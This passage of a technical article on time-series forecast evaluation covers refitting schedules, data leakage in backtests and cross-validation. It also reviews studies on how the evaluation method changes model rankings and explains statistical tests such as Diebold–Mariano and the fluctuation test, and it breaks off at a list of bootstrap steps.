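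The effect of the refitting schedule can be similar in size to the gaps between good models. In Zanotti (2025), *The cost of ensembling*, the three most accurate single models on M5 had scaled errors of 0.739, 0.755 and 0.760, so the second and third were 2% and 3% worse than the first. Among the averages of two to five models that the study also tested, those built from the fastest models lost less than 2% in accuracy on M5 and 3% on VN1 when they were never refitted. Differences of this size can reorder the leading models, so each model in a backtest should follow the refitting schedule it would have in operation. Zanotti suggests refitting only when errors pass a threshold. A backtest of that policy must trigger each refit using only errors the operator would have known at the time.

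### Errors by horizon and by origin

A backtest produces a grid of errors, with a row for each origin and a column for each step of the horizon. Averaging the whole grid into one number hides how the errors vary between origins, which is most of the reason for testing several. The invented figures below are a model's mean absolute errors, in thousands of requests, for a three-day forecast from four origins.

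| Origin (midnight after) | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 5 March | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 8 March | 1.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 11 March | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 3.3 | 1.85 | 2.05 |

The overall mean of 2.05 thousand is not representative of any of the four forecasts. In the bottom row, the error is higher for the second day than for the third because a surge arrived on 10 March, the second day of one window. In the rows for the other three windows, the error grows by about 0.4 thousand a day, which is the figure an operator needs when deciding how far ahead to plan.

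A backtest with few origins can also show error varying with the horizon by chance. The R Project's guide applies an ARIMA model to a series of independent random draws, where every step ahead is equally hard to forecast. With eight origins, the average error still rises from 3.6% of the series mean one step ahead to 4.8% three steps ahead.

### Many windows, few conditions

QuitoBench, a benchmark Xue and colleagues built from Alipay traffic, moves the origin one step at a time, so the number of windows per series is the length of the test data minus the horizon, plus 1. The test data cover the 23 days from 28 July to 19 August 2023, which is 3,312 points for each ten-minute series and 552 for each hourly one. At a 48-hour horizon, an hourly series gives 505 windows, but its 552 hours contain only 11 non-overlapping two-day stretches. At a 512-hour horizon, it gives 41 windows, which all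 have 472 of their 512 hours in common.

(An appendix to the paper describes a different split, with about 1,536 hourly points and 590 ten-minute points. Its figure of up to 1,489 windows comes from there. Those test periods would last 64 days and four days.)

Xue and colleagues used every possible origin because a score from a few windows depends on where those windows begin. Using every origin removes that dependence, but the backtest still covers only the conditions in its date range. No window contains Singles' Day, China's big online shopping event on 11 November, and a model that handles August well may do badly then. Having 1,290 series does not help, because they all cover the same dates, as the series in M5 do.

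GIFT-Eval (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) uses far fewer windows. It reserves the last 10% of each dataset for testing and divides it into non-overlapping windows as long as the horizon. Xue and colleagues add that the number of windows is capped at 20. For a two-year hourly series, these rules give 20 windows covering 40 days at a 48-hour horizon, and four windows covering 80 days at a 480-hour horizon. Half of GIFT-Eval's series have fewer than 200 points, which leaves much less data for testing.

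| Backtest of an hourly series | Horizon (hours) | Windows | Separate stretches | Days tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web service, weekly step | 168 | 52 | 52 | 364 |
| Web service, hourly step | 168 | 8,593 | 52 | 365 |
| QuitoBench | 48 | 505 | 11 | 23 |
| GIFT-Eval rules, two-year series | 48 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Hewamalage and colleagues warn that even a rolling-origin backtest will grossly underestimate the error if an abrupt break comes after the end of the data. If the process is changing gradually, the latest windows may already reflect the new conditions, so the operator should examine their errors separately before averaging them with those from older windows.

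### Leaks inside a backtest

Leakage occurs when information from after the origin reaches the model, and a backtest with many origins gives it many chances.

Preprocessing is a common source of leakage. Suppose an analyst divides the whole series by its maximum before the backtest starts. If the maximum is a surge of 160 thousand requests in the second year, an earlier peak of 64 thousand becomes 0.4, so the training data contain information about a much larger value still to come. Smoothing with a centred average also leaks future values. A 25-hour average centred on 09:00 includes the values up to 21:00, so a surge that adds 100 thousand requests at noon raises the 09:00 average by 4 thousand, three hours before the surge happens. Splitting the whole series into trend and seasonal parts leaks too, as does computing summary features from it, such as the strength of its seasonality. The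 remedy is to recompute each quantity at every origin from the data up to that point. Hewamalage and colleagues note that this can take a lot of computation.

Test data can leak into training through the targets. A model that forecasts a week ahead is trained on pairs of a past input and the week that followed it. If the analyst assigns pairs to the training set by input date, the targets of pairs from the last week before the origin will include values from the test window. The training set should hold only pairs whose target week ends by the origin.

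Inputs for the forecast period should also be limited to what was known at each origin. A backtest of electricity demand that uses recorded temperatures gives the model a perfect weather forecast. The analyst should instead use archived weather forecasts issued before each origin.

Revised data are harder to spot. Suppose the web service removes automated requests from its logs a few days late, so that Monday's noon count of 60 thousand becomes 52 thousand by Friday. A backtest on the cleaned logs gives the model 52 thousand, but the live model would have read 60 thousand on Monday. Keeping a dated copy of the data as they stood at each origin solves this. Without these copies, the operator can use only data old enough to be final, which makes the gap longer.

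Tuning on the test windows spoils a backtest, just as it spoils a single held-out period. The settings can instead be chosen at each origin with a smaller backtest on earlier data. Tuning on the first windows and testing on the rest takes less computation, but if each part covers only half a year, neither includes every season. Zanotti's refitting studies took many model settings from leading competition entries, and the M5 entrants had developed theirs with data from the year the studies later used for testing. This leak is mild and affects every refitting schedule alike, so it probably does not explain the results.

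A simple check catches most leaks in the code. The analyst replaces every value after an origin with zeros, except legitimate future inputs, and runs the forecast again. If the forecast changes, later data are reaching the model. The check cannot detect tuning on the test windows, the use of revised data, or a pretrained model whose training data already contained the test series.

### Cross-validation as an alternative

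Some series are too short for a rolling-origin backtest. For example, 36 monthly values allow only one origin if the first fit uses two years of data and the horizon is 12 months. Cross-validation uses such data more fully. In its standard form, $k$-fold cross-validation, the analyst randomly divides the observations into, say, five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been the test set once.

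Random splits suit time series poorly because they let a model interpolate instead of forecast. If the counts at 13:00 and 15:00 are in the training set, the model can estimate the 14:00 count by interpolating between those two values. Blocked cross-validation keeps each fold as one continuous stretch, and some versions also discard the observations on either side of the test block because they are correlated with it.

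Purged cross-validation, which Marcos López de Prado developed in 2017 for financial data, removes training examples that could leak information about the test block. Purging drops every training example whose target period overlaps the block. With a one-week horizon, that removes the examples from the last week before the block. An embargo then drops a stretch of examples after the block, since the test data may still influence them. In the combinatorial version, the analyst might cut the series into six blocks and hold out two at a time. There are 15 ways to do this, and each block is in the test set five times. The results combine into five complete passes through the data, so the analyst gets five scores instead of the one a single backtest gives.

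Hewamalage and colleagues report that Bergmeir and others showed even random $k$-fold cross-validation to be valid for models that forecast from a fixed number of past values, provided that the series is stationary and the model leaves no correlation in its errors. An analyst can check the errors with the Ljung–Box test. The result does not extend to exponential smoothing or recurrent neural networks, which carry a running state through the series and cannot easily skip a missing block. Cerqueira and colleagues found that blocked cross-validation worked best for stationary series, while tests that keep the order of time were better for series that change. Hewamalage and colleagues object that the models in that comparison had no means of handling the changes. They suggest that cross-validation may become valid again once a transformation, such as taking differences, has made the series stationary.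 They advise rolling the origin when the series is long enough and otherwise using cross-validation with these checks.

For a service whose traffic changes, the main objection to cross-validation is that it trains on the future. Suppose a large customer joins in June and adds 20,000 requests to every hour. When June is the test block, the training data include July to December, so the model has already learned the new traffic level. In a rolling-origin backtest, a model with an origin at the end of May has no data on the new customer, which matches what the operator had at the time.

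## How often the evaluation method changes the winner

An analyst may use a test to estimate a model's future error and to choose among several models, and a test can work well for one purpose and badly for the other. Suppose the web service's two models will have errors of 10 and 11 thousand requests next year. If a test gives errors of 10.6 and 10.5 thousand, both estimates are close, but the analyst would pick the wrong model. Test errors of 13 and 14 thousand would be much too high but would still lead to the right choice.

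### Estimating the later error

*Evaluating time series forecasting models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič, 2019) compared eleven ways of estimating a model's error on 62 real series, such as water use, electricity load, air quality and river flow. Most of the series were half-hourly, hourly or daily. Each method used the first 70% of a series to estimate the error of a model that forecasts one step ahead. The researchers then retrained the model on all of that 70%, measured its true error on the last 30%, and ranked the methods by how close their estimates were to the true error.

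Four of the methods were versions of cross-validation. The others always tested on later data than they trained on. They included a static split, several rolling-origin backtests, and "repeated holdout", which trains on a fixed length of data before each of ten random origins and tests on the stretch that follows.

A statistical test classified 31 of the series as stationary and 31 as non-stationary. On the stationary series, cross-validation with random splits gave estimates closest to the actual error on later data, followed by repeated holdout. On the non-stationary series, the static split and repeated holdout came closest, and random cross-validation was among the worst.

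Cross-validation also tended to underestimate the error, which is consistent with its use of future data, while methods that preserve time order tended to overestimate it. One likely reason for the overestimates is that these methods train on less data. A static split inside the first 70% of a series trains on only 49% of the whole series, while the model whose error it estimates trains on the full 70%.

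The same effect may explain why the static split did better than the rolling-origin backtests on non-stationary series. Most of those backtests cut the data into ten blocks and first trained on only one, so their averages included errors from models with very little training data. An operator can avoid this by placing the first origin late enough, as in the web service example, where the first fit uses a full year of data.

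Cerqueira and colleagues simulated three stationary processes, with 1,000 series of 200 values for each. Rolling-origin backtests gave the best estimates for one process and the worst for another, and the methods hardly differed on the third. The results on real series are more relevant to a changing service, but they come from only 31 series of each type. Each "true" error is also noisy because it comes from a single later period.

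### Picking the best of 50 models

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, turned from estimating errors to choosing models. They used 3,111 series, most of them daily series from the M4 competition, and 50 models, which were eleven algorithms with various settings. Each of ten evaluation methods chose one model from the first 70% of a series. The last 30% then showed which model was really the best, and how much higher the error of the chosen one was. Six of the ten methods scored as follows:

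| Method | Picked the best model | Typical extra error, all series | Typical extra error, series under 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling origin, expanding window | 9% | 0.28% | 1.39% |
| Blocked cross-validation | 10% | 0.29% | 1.34% |
| Random cross-validation | 9% | 0.32% | 1.30% |
| Rolling origin, sliding window | 7% | 0.34% | 1.70% |
| Repeated holdout | 8% | 0.35% | 1.40% |
| Static split | 7% | 0.58% | 2.25% |

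No evaluation method picked the best model more than 10% of the time, compared with 2% for a random choice. However, the chosen model was typically less than 1% worse than the best. The static split was clearly the weakest method, and the others were nearly equal. Even random cross-validation, which the 2019 comparison had found unreliable for estimating errors on changing series, was almost as good as the best method at choosing models.

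The loss in accuracy was small, probably because many of the 50 models were the same algorithm with different settings, and because good models tend to differ little on one-step forecasts of a daily series. The loss can be much larger elsewhere. In the invented year with three disturbed months, an operator who picked model A instead of B would have had an 11% higher error. Cerqueira and colleagues also found some series with large losses under every method.

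### A reversal at one monitoring station

*Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón, 2026) compares three methods for forecasting PM10, the concentration of airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, one to seven days ahead. The methods are persistence, SARIMA (ARIMA with a seasonal part) and XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. The data are 2,350 daily values from one station in Elche, Spain.

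In a static split, XGBoost was trained on 2017–2022 and tested on 325 days of 2023, and it beat persistence at all seven horizons, with skill between 0.231 and 0.299. In a rolling-origin backtest over 2020–2023 with 47 monthly test windows, its skill one day ahead fell to −0.192, meaning its error was 19% higher than that of persistence, and it failed to beat persistence in 34 of the 47 windows. Its skill was slightly negative or close to zero at two to four days, and between 0.067 and 0.137 at five to seven days. SARIMA beat XGBoost at every horizon in the backtest, and its skill was always positive, ranging from 0.027 at one day to 0.203 at six.

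This does not show that the evaluation method caused the change, because the test years and the refitting changed at the same time. The static split tested only 2023, while the backtest also covered 2020, the year of the first pandemic lockdowns. Coverage was also poor in the early years, so the first backtest window had at most about 670 days of training data, compared with 1,645 in the static split. XGBoost may need more data than SARIMA.

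In García Crespi and colleagues' study, the ranking of XGBoost and persistence reversed at short horizons. They give no static result for SARIMA, so their static split never ranked XGBoost above it. They ran no significance tests.

Monahan and da Silva (2026) later tried to repeat the result in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, with little success. They used another compilation of data from the same station, with values for 84% of days. In their rolling-origin run, XGBoost had a one-day-ahead skill of +0.128, compared with −0.192 in the original result. When they applied a stricter rule for discarding incomplete data, the skill fell to −0.148, but SARIMA's lead over XGBoost did not return. They also tried 30 start dates for the refitting calendar, and the start date accounted for 88.5% of the variation in XGBoost's one-day skill among the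 changes they tested. None of the one-day differences between the three models was statistically significant.

### Holding the scored dates fixed

Monahan and da Silva ran a larger study that avoids the main weakness of the Elche comparison. They used daily PM10 data from 2015 to 2023 at 425 European and 365 US stations, and the same three types of model. At each station, the static split and the rolling-origin backtest used the same forecast origins, the start of each month in the last two years. Both methods therefore tested the models on the same days, so the test period could not explain any difference in ranking. They fitted each model once for the static split and refitted it every month for the backtest.

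To measure how far the ranking moved, the study defines a Protocol Sensitivity Score. It starts from Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs. The score is the average of $1-\tau$ over the $H$ horizons:

$$\mathrm{PSS} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(1-\tau_h\right)$$

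Here $H = 7$ and $\tau_h$ compares the two methods' rankings at horizon $h$. The score is 0 if the rankings are identical, 2 if they are completely reversed, and 1 on average if they are unrelated.

Three models form three pairs, so if one pair changes order, $\tau$ is (2 − 1)/3 and $1-\tau$ is 0.67. Suppose the static split ranks XGBoost first, SARIMA second and persistence third, and the backtest swaps the first two at five of the seven horizons. The score is then 5 × 0.67 / 7 = 0.48. If the backtest instead swaps the last two at all seven horizons, the score rises to 0.67, even though both methods rank XGBoost first. The study therefore also counts the stations where the two methods pick different winners on at least four of the seven horizons.

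The average score was 0.801 in Europe and 0.772 in the US, so a typical ranking had more than one of its three pairs in the opposite order. The winner changed at 35.3% of European stations and 31.5% of US ones. The effect was largest for one-day-ahead forecasts, where the two methods picked different winners in 47% of European cases.

Some ranking changes would occur whatever the analyst did, so Monahan and da Silva also measured how much the ranking moves when the method stays the same. They shifted the end of the static split's training data by one or three months, and moved the backtest's refitting calendar by 15 days. In both cases they refitted every model. The European results were:

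| Change to the evaluation | Score, 3 models | Winner changes, 3 models | Winner changes, 9 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static split to rolling origin, same scored days | 0.801 | 35.3% | 60.2% |
| Static training end moved, same scored days | 0.072 | 0.8% | 27.2% |
| Refitting calendar moved, same scored days | 0.230 | 4.9% | 22.8% |
| Refitting calendar moved, different scored days | 0.721 | – | 85.9% |

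With three models, switching evaluation methods changed the ranking about 3.5 times as much as shifting the refitting dates did. Still, a two-week shift in those dates, a choice few papers mention, changed the winner at 4.9% of stations, which is a warning for anyone who compares models with a single backtest.

The winner changed more often when the comparison grew to nine models, with seasonal naive, exponential smoothing and four other methods added. It changed at 60.2% of European stations and 67.4% of US ones. The average score fell to 0.540, because weak models such as persistence stayed near the bottom under both methods and the score counts every pair equally. Most of the changes were among the strong models, which are the ones an operator chooses between.

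The 35.3% figure may be somewhat high for stations in general. The researchers fixed their whole procedure, then ran it once on 791 European stations they had set aside. The winner changed at 20.3% of the 271 ordinary background stations, all in only four countries, and at 23.1% of the 520 stations near traffic or industry. The average scores were 0.676 and 0.701, respectively.

### The choice of scored days

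The last row of the table comes from a mistake that the researchers found and corrected. In an early version of the test, moving the refitting calendar also moved the days on which the models were scored. The result was 0.721, almost as high as the 0.801 for switching methods. It fell to 0.230 once the researchers held the scored days fixed. With nine models, changing the scored days changed the winner at 85.9% of stations, more often than switching methods did.

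Monahan and da Silva considered this a flaw in the comparison because they wanted to isolate the effect of the method. But an operator has to choose which days to score, and these results suggest that two rolling-origin backtests that cover the same two years but score different days can disagree about the best model nearly as much as a static split and a backtest do.

The small number of forecasts is a plausible cause, since monthly origins over two years give each model only about 24 errors at each horizon. If the differences between two models' errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and are independent from month to month, their mean has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{24}$, or about $0.2\sigma$. A lead must therefore be about $0.4\sigma$ to be clearly more than chance. A few days of Saharan dust, which can raise PM10 in southern Europe to several times its usual level, could easily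 reorder models that are closer than that.

The web service can avoid this by making a forecast every midnight in its backtest. Every day of the year then counts towards the result, and the ranking no longer depends on which day of the month the analyst chose.

When the researchers repeated the monthly evaluation with small shifts and combined the rankings from up to 15 runs of one method, the winner in Europe still differed from the other method's at 33–37% of stations. The runs all scored the same days, so combining them could average out the effect of the refitting dates but not the effect of the days scored.

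### Old training data

An obvious objection to the study is that its static split was unusually weak. It trained models on the first 75% of the data that preceded the two-year test period and left the rest unused. At the median European station, the training data ended 637 days before the test began (625 days in the US). The researchers kept this design to stay close to the Elche study. But a model may rank lower simply because its training data ended nearly two years earlier, and few operators would run a model that out of date.

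The 637-day gap between training and test explains little of the disagreement between the methods. When the researchers repeated the European analysis with a static split that trained right up to the start of the test, the average score fell only from 0.801 to 0.773. At individual stations, the score changed by 0.073 on average, which is less than 0.095, the smallest step it can take with three models and seven horizons.

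The re-run shows that removing the first 637 days of delay barely mattered, but it does not rule out old training data as a factor, because the lack of monthly refits may still matter a great deal. Even without the gap, the static models receive no new data during the two-year test, so their most recent training data are about a year old on average and nearly two years old by the end. The backtest's models are never more than about a month behind.

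In Zanotti's retail studies, models fitted to each series separately performed steadily worse as they were refitted less often. The PM10 study also fitted its models separately at each station.

### Close contests

The models were close at most stations. Monahan and da Silva applied the Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether two models' errors differ by more than chance, and found a significant difference at only 83 of the 425 European stations. Rankings changed more at the other 342, where the average sensitivity score was 0.844, compared with 0.624 at those 83.

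This makes the 35.3% less alarming. It measures how often the winner changes across stations, not how much accuracy is lost. At a station where two models are practically equal, a change of winner may make almost no difference to accuracy. Similarly, in the 2021 comparison by Cerqueira and colleagues, picking the wrong one of 50 models typically reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

But the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two models are equal, because with only about 24 errors per model at each horizon, a model could be 10% better and still fail the test. For each station and horizon, the study also computed a "model confidence set", the group of models that could not be ruled out as the best. This group contained all three models in 65.3% of cases under the rolling-origin backtest, but in only 9.1% under the static split. An analyst who used the static split would therefore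 often have reported a clear winner where the backtest found none.

An operator cannot easily tell in advance whether a series is unstable. Features of each station's data, such as volatility, explained only about 10% of the variation in scores. The operator can test for instability by rerunning the comparison with a shifted refitting calendar and a different set of scored days. If the winner changes but the models' errors stay within a few per cent of each other, the web service can use the model that is cheaper to run. If the winner changes and the errors differ widely, some periods suit one model and some the other, and the operator needs to find out which.

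### From a whole dataset to a single window

A backtest that reliably finds the best model for a year may not find the best one for tomorrow. The clearest measurement of this comes from *A Verifier from the Past*, which compared altered versions, or "views", of a series' history. A view might keep only the most recent half of the history, or replace the values with the differences between them. One pretrained model with fixed parameters made a forecast from each view, and rolling-origin backtests on earlier data ranked the views.

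The backtest's top-ranked view was the best one for 19% of whole tasks, where the rank correlation was 0.63, and for about 11% of single windows, where it was 0.25. With about 50 views to choose from, this is better than chance, but an operator who relied on the top-ranked view for one particular forecast would usually miss the best one. In each window, the top-ranked view delivered only about 27% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have.

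Choosing views by backtest was still much better than choosing them at random. With the pretrained model Chronos-2, averaging the ordinary forecast with forecasts from two views selected by backtest lowered the MASE by 0.76%, while using two random views raised it by 4.8%. The backtest is good at rejecting views that are bad for a whole dataset.

The possible gains are larger when the view is chosen for each window rather than once per task. On 53 tasks with four pretrained models, the paper's method improved the forecast distributions by 0.4–1.3%. The best single view for each task would have improved them by 1.4–4.1%, and the best view for each window by 17–19%. The last range is unrealistic as a target because it depends on choosing views after the outcome is known, so it includes gains from luck.

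Pooling backtests across series can improve the choice, as can using more history from the same series. On 41 tasks, choosing one set of views from the pooled backtests gave better forecasts on average than choosing separately for each series, particularly where single series had little history. A company with many similar services could do the same.

These candidates were all views of the same data given to one model, and different models may be easier to tell apart. If the result carries over, the web service should use its backtest to choose one model for the coming months and be wary of switching every night to whichever model did best last week. Switching is more promising when the operator knows something specific about the next day, such as a planned sale, and has backtest results from earlier days of the same kind.

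## Comparing models whose relative accuracy changes over time

A backtest gives the operator each model's errors for the same hours. The model with the lower average error may have done better by chance or because of conditions that will not return. In the invented year with three disturbed months, model B's average error was 1,500 requests lower than A's, although A was better in nine of the twelve months.

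### The Diebold–Mariano test

Tests of forecast accuracy start from the loss differential, $d_t = |e_t^A| - |e_t^B|$, which is positive when B is closer to the outcome. Squared error or pinball loss can take the place of absolute error. In the test that Diebold and Mariano published in 1995, the analyst divides the average differential $\bar d$ by an estimate of its standard error:

$$\mathrm{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k\right)}}, \qquad \hat\gamma_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=k+1}^{n}(d_t-\bar d)(d_{t-k}-\bar d)$$

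Here $n$ is the number of forecasts and $h$ is the horizon, measured in units of the interval between consecutive forecasts. $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differentials, and $\hat\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differentials $k$ steps apart. If the two forecasts are equally accurate on average and $n$ is large, the statistic falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

With few forecasts, the test finds a difference too often. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed the usual correction in 1997. The analyst multiplies the statistic by

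$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

and compares the result with Student's $t$ distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. The factor is 0.98 for 359 forecasts seven steps ahead, but 0.79 for 12 forecasts three steps ahead.

In the invented year, the differential is −2 thousand in nine months and +12 thousand in three. If the months are independent, $h = 1$ and only the variance, 36.75, matters, so the uncorrected statistic is 1.5 / 1.75 = 0.86. The correction is equivalent to using a standard error of 1.83, which lowers the statistic to 0.82. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large in about 43% of years, so a full year of data does not settle which model is better. If the three disturbed months were June, July and August, the differentials in neighbouring months would have a correlation of 0.53, and allowing for it would lower the statistic to about 0.6.

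Forecasts more than one step ahead always need the covariance terms. Suppose the operator forecasts, every midnight, the total traffic seven days later. Forecasts from two successive nights share six of their seven days, so an unforeseen event on any of those six affects both. Clark and McCracken (2009), in *Nested Forecast Model Comparisons*, note that even a well-specified model's $h$-step forecast errors are correlated in this way up to $h-1$ steps apart. If the correlation between differentials falls linearly from 6/7 at one night apart to zero at seven, the variance of the mean differential is seven times what it would be under independence. The 359 nightly forecasts then carry as much information as about 51 independent ones, and a test statistic of 3.0 calculated without the covariance terms drops to 1.1 when they are included.

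The estimated covariances can be negative, and sometimes they outweigh the variance. The total is then negative and the statistic cannot be computed. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) found in *Forecast evaluation tests and negative long-run variance estimates in small samples* that this often happens in small samples of multi-step forecasts. Many analysts therefore use a scheme that gives distant covariances less weight and keeps the total from going negative.

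The normal distribution also gives the wrong threshold when one model is a special case of the other, such as the same regression with and without a promotion calendar. If promotions have no effect, the two models are identical apart from estimation error, and the variance of their differential shrinks towards zero as the training data grow. Clark and McCracken use simulated data to find the right threshold for these cases.

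### When the gap itself changes

The test is valid if the differential has a constant mean, a constant variance, and covariances that depend only on the time between two forecasts. A service whose traffic changes in June may violate all three conditions. If model A is more accurate until June and model B is more accurate afterwards, the average differential for the year doesn't describe either period.

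Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, argues that the conditions hold more often than one might expect. Two models' errors can change a great deal while the difference between them (the differential) does not, for example when both models miss a lasting rise in traffic by the same amount. Changes that recur at a steady rate are also compatible with the test, because the differential then has a stable long-run mean. Diebold recommends plotting the differential and checking it for trends and breaks. Rossi's review of forecasting in unstable conditions notes that a break in a model's parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for its relative accuracy to change. The analyst should therefore check for changes in the errors as well as in the model.

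If the mean differential does change, the Diebold–Mariano test becomes too cautious. The usual variance estimate measures each differential against the average for the whole period, so it counts a slow drift as correlated noise. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, simulated 150 independent differentials with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that moved from −0.3 to +0.3. The models were equally accurate on average, so a 5% test should have found a difference in 5% of simulations. The Diebold–Mariano test found one in 1%, and it was also slow to detect real differences. Using a local average in the variance estimate restored the rate to 5%.

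Modifying the test can change the conclusion. For one-quarter-ahead forecasts of UK house-price growth over 132 quarters, the p-value was 0.21 with the usual test and 0.036 with the modified one, in favour of a simple model that used only past growth.

The modified test assesses the average difference in accuracy between two models over the period tested, and models that tie in one period may differ in another. An operator choosing a model for next year also has to allow for a different number of disturbed months. Using the local average removes part of that uncertainty from the standard error, so the modified test can make one model's lead look more likely to last than it is.

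### Whether present conditions predict the winner

An operator who can switch models may care less about the yearly average than about which model to use next. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, developed a test for this purpose. Its null hypothesis is that nothing known at the forecast origin helps to predict which model will have the smaller error:

$$E\left[d_{t+1} \mid \mathcal{F}_t\right] = 0$$

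where $\mathcal{F}_t$ is the information available at time $t$. The analyst chooses a few variables known at the origin, such as the last differential or whether traffic is currently disturbed, and tests whether they predict the next differential.

Take the invented year with the disturbed months in June, July and August, and suppose the operator chooses a model at the end of each month for the next one. That gives eleven choices:

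| Current month | Choices | Average differential next month | Better model next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | −0.25 | A |
| Disturbed | 3 | +7.33 | B |

Switching by this rule gives an average error of 13.5 thousand requests over the eleven months, compared with 13.6 thousand for always using B. The rule gains little because it misses the start of the disturbance in June and stays with B too long in September.

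For one-step forecasts grouped this way, the analyst computes the test statistic by squaring the sum of the differentials in each group, dividing by the sum of their squares, and adding the results across groups. The ordinary group gives (−2)² / 172 = 0.02 and the disturbed group 22² / 292 = 1.66. The total of 1.68 is far below the 5% threshold of 5.99 for two groups, so the apparent pattern may be due to chance. If the disturbed months were March, July and November, an ordinary month would follow each of them, and the same rule would choose B in the wrong months.

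Giacomini and White compare forecasting methods, where a method includes the model, the estimation procedure and the amount of data used. A large model may describe the process better than a small one but forecast worse because its parameter estimates are imprecise. Their theory allows the process to change over time but requires a training window of limited length, so it does not cover backtests with an expanding window.

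Diebold disagrees with this focus on methods, arguing that the 1995 test was meant for comparing forecasts and that economists misuse it to choose between models. In simple, stable settings, methods that use the whole sample, such as penalising a model's fit for its number of parameters, are more efficient than holding data back. Giacomini and White argue that the process behind economic data is rarely stable, and that a forecaster needs to know how the fitted method will perform. Their argument is stronger for a service whose traffic changes, because a model that fits last year's traffic well may describe a pattern that has ended.

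In *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, Zhu and Timmermann (2020) argue that the null hypothesis of equal conditional expected accuracy cannot be true when the analyst re-estimates the models on a rolling window. For squared error, if $\mu$ is the best possible forecast and the models forecast $f$ and $g$, the expected loss differential is $(f-\mu)^2 - (g-\mu)^2$. This is zero only if the forecasts are the same or lie equally far from $\mu$ on opposite sides, and the null hypothesis requires it to be zero at every origin. In practice, a rejection is a reason to backtest a switching rule, and to adopt the rule only if it lowers the error on later data.

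### Following the gap through time

To find out when one model was better, Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, proposed the fluctuation test. The analyst moves a window of $m$ forecasts through the test period and computes at each position

$$F_t = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt{m}}\sum_{j \in \text{window } t} d_j$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance of the differentials plus twice their covariances, estimated over the whole period. The plot of $F_t$ shows which model was ahead at each time and by how much.

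The test covers many windows, so it needs a higher threshold than 1.96. A year of weekly differentials contains five separate ten-week windows, and the chance that at least one falls outside ±1.96 when the models are equally good is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. When the window is a fifth of the test period, the 5% threshold is about 3.2. If $\hat\sigma$ is 6 thousand requests and B leads by an average of 5 thousand over ten weeks, $F_t$ is 2.6. That would be significant if the operator had chosen those ten weeks in advance, but not if it is the largest value from 43 overlapping windows.

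The fluctuation test suits changes that last for much of the test period. Its error rate becomes unreliable with very short windows, so it is of little use for a surge that lasts an afternoon. For a lasting change, Giacomini and Rossi offer a "one-time reversal" test, in which the alternatives to equal accuracy are that one model was always better or that the better model changed once.

In *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, Martins and Perron (2015) instead apply general tests for breaks to the average loss differential. They find that the fluctuation and reversal tests can miss changes when their variance estimates allow for correlation, because a shift in the differential inflates those estimates, much as it does in the Diebold–Mariano test.

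If the operator suspects a particular cause for the change in relative accuracy, a test can include it. In *Comparing Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan let the accuracy gap between models change when an observed variable crosses a threshold estimated from the data. For the web service, that variable could be the database's response time. The critical values have to allow for the search over thresholds, because trying many thresholds makes the test more likely to find a difference by chance.

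### Choosing the split after seeing the results

A backtest's result also depends on where the test period begins. An analyst who tries several starting points and reports the most favourable one is more likely to find a difference where there is none. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculated the effect for a regression with one useless extra parameter, tested against the same regression without it. If the analyst picks the most favourable starting point between 10% and 90% of the way through the data, a test at the 5% level finds a significant improvement 15% of the time. Even limiting the search to starting points between 80% and 90% raises the rate above 10%.

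Short test periods at the end of the data produce most of the false results, and real improvements are easiest to detect when the test starts early. The operator with two years of traffic should therefore fix the first origin in advance, placing it no later than the point where the model has enough training data. This precaution by one analyst may not be enough if a whole field works on the same data and later researchers adopt the split that gave earlier ones good results.

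Hansen and Timmermann correct for testing many splits by comparing the smallest p-value with a stricter threshold. That p-value may need to be 1% or less to keep the overall error rate at 5%.

Researchers may also be tempted to choose the training-window length that gives the result they want. *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (Rossi and Inoue, 2012) reports that published studies of exchange-rate forecasts have used windows from 42 to 216 observations. An arbitrary window can also hide a real difference, for example if a model is better only when it trains on recent data. Rossi and Inoue compute the test statistic for every window length from 15% to 85% of the sample, then take either the largest absolute value or the average. Their critical values account for trying many lengths, so the conclusion does not depend on one choice. When they applied the method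 to exchange rates, they found stronger evidence that economic models could forecast them.

For two years of daily data, the range is 110 to 620 days. The method requires hundreds of backtests, which take little compute for regressions but too much for most neural networks. Its theory also requires the data to be stationary if the models are equally accurate, so it does not replace the tests for a changing gap in accuracy.

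### Resampling whole days or weeks

An interval for the average gap is often more useful than a p-value, because it shows how large or small the advantage could plausibly be. Resampling, or bootstrapping, gives one without a formula for the standard error. For a year of hourly forecasts, the steps are:

1. Compute the differential for every hour and group the hours into 52 whole weeks.
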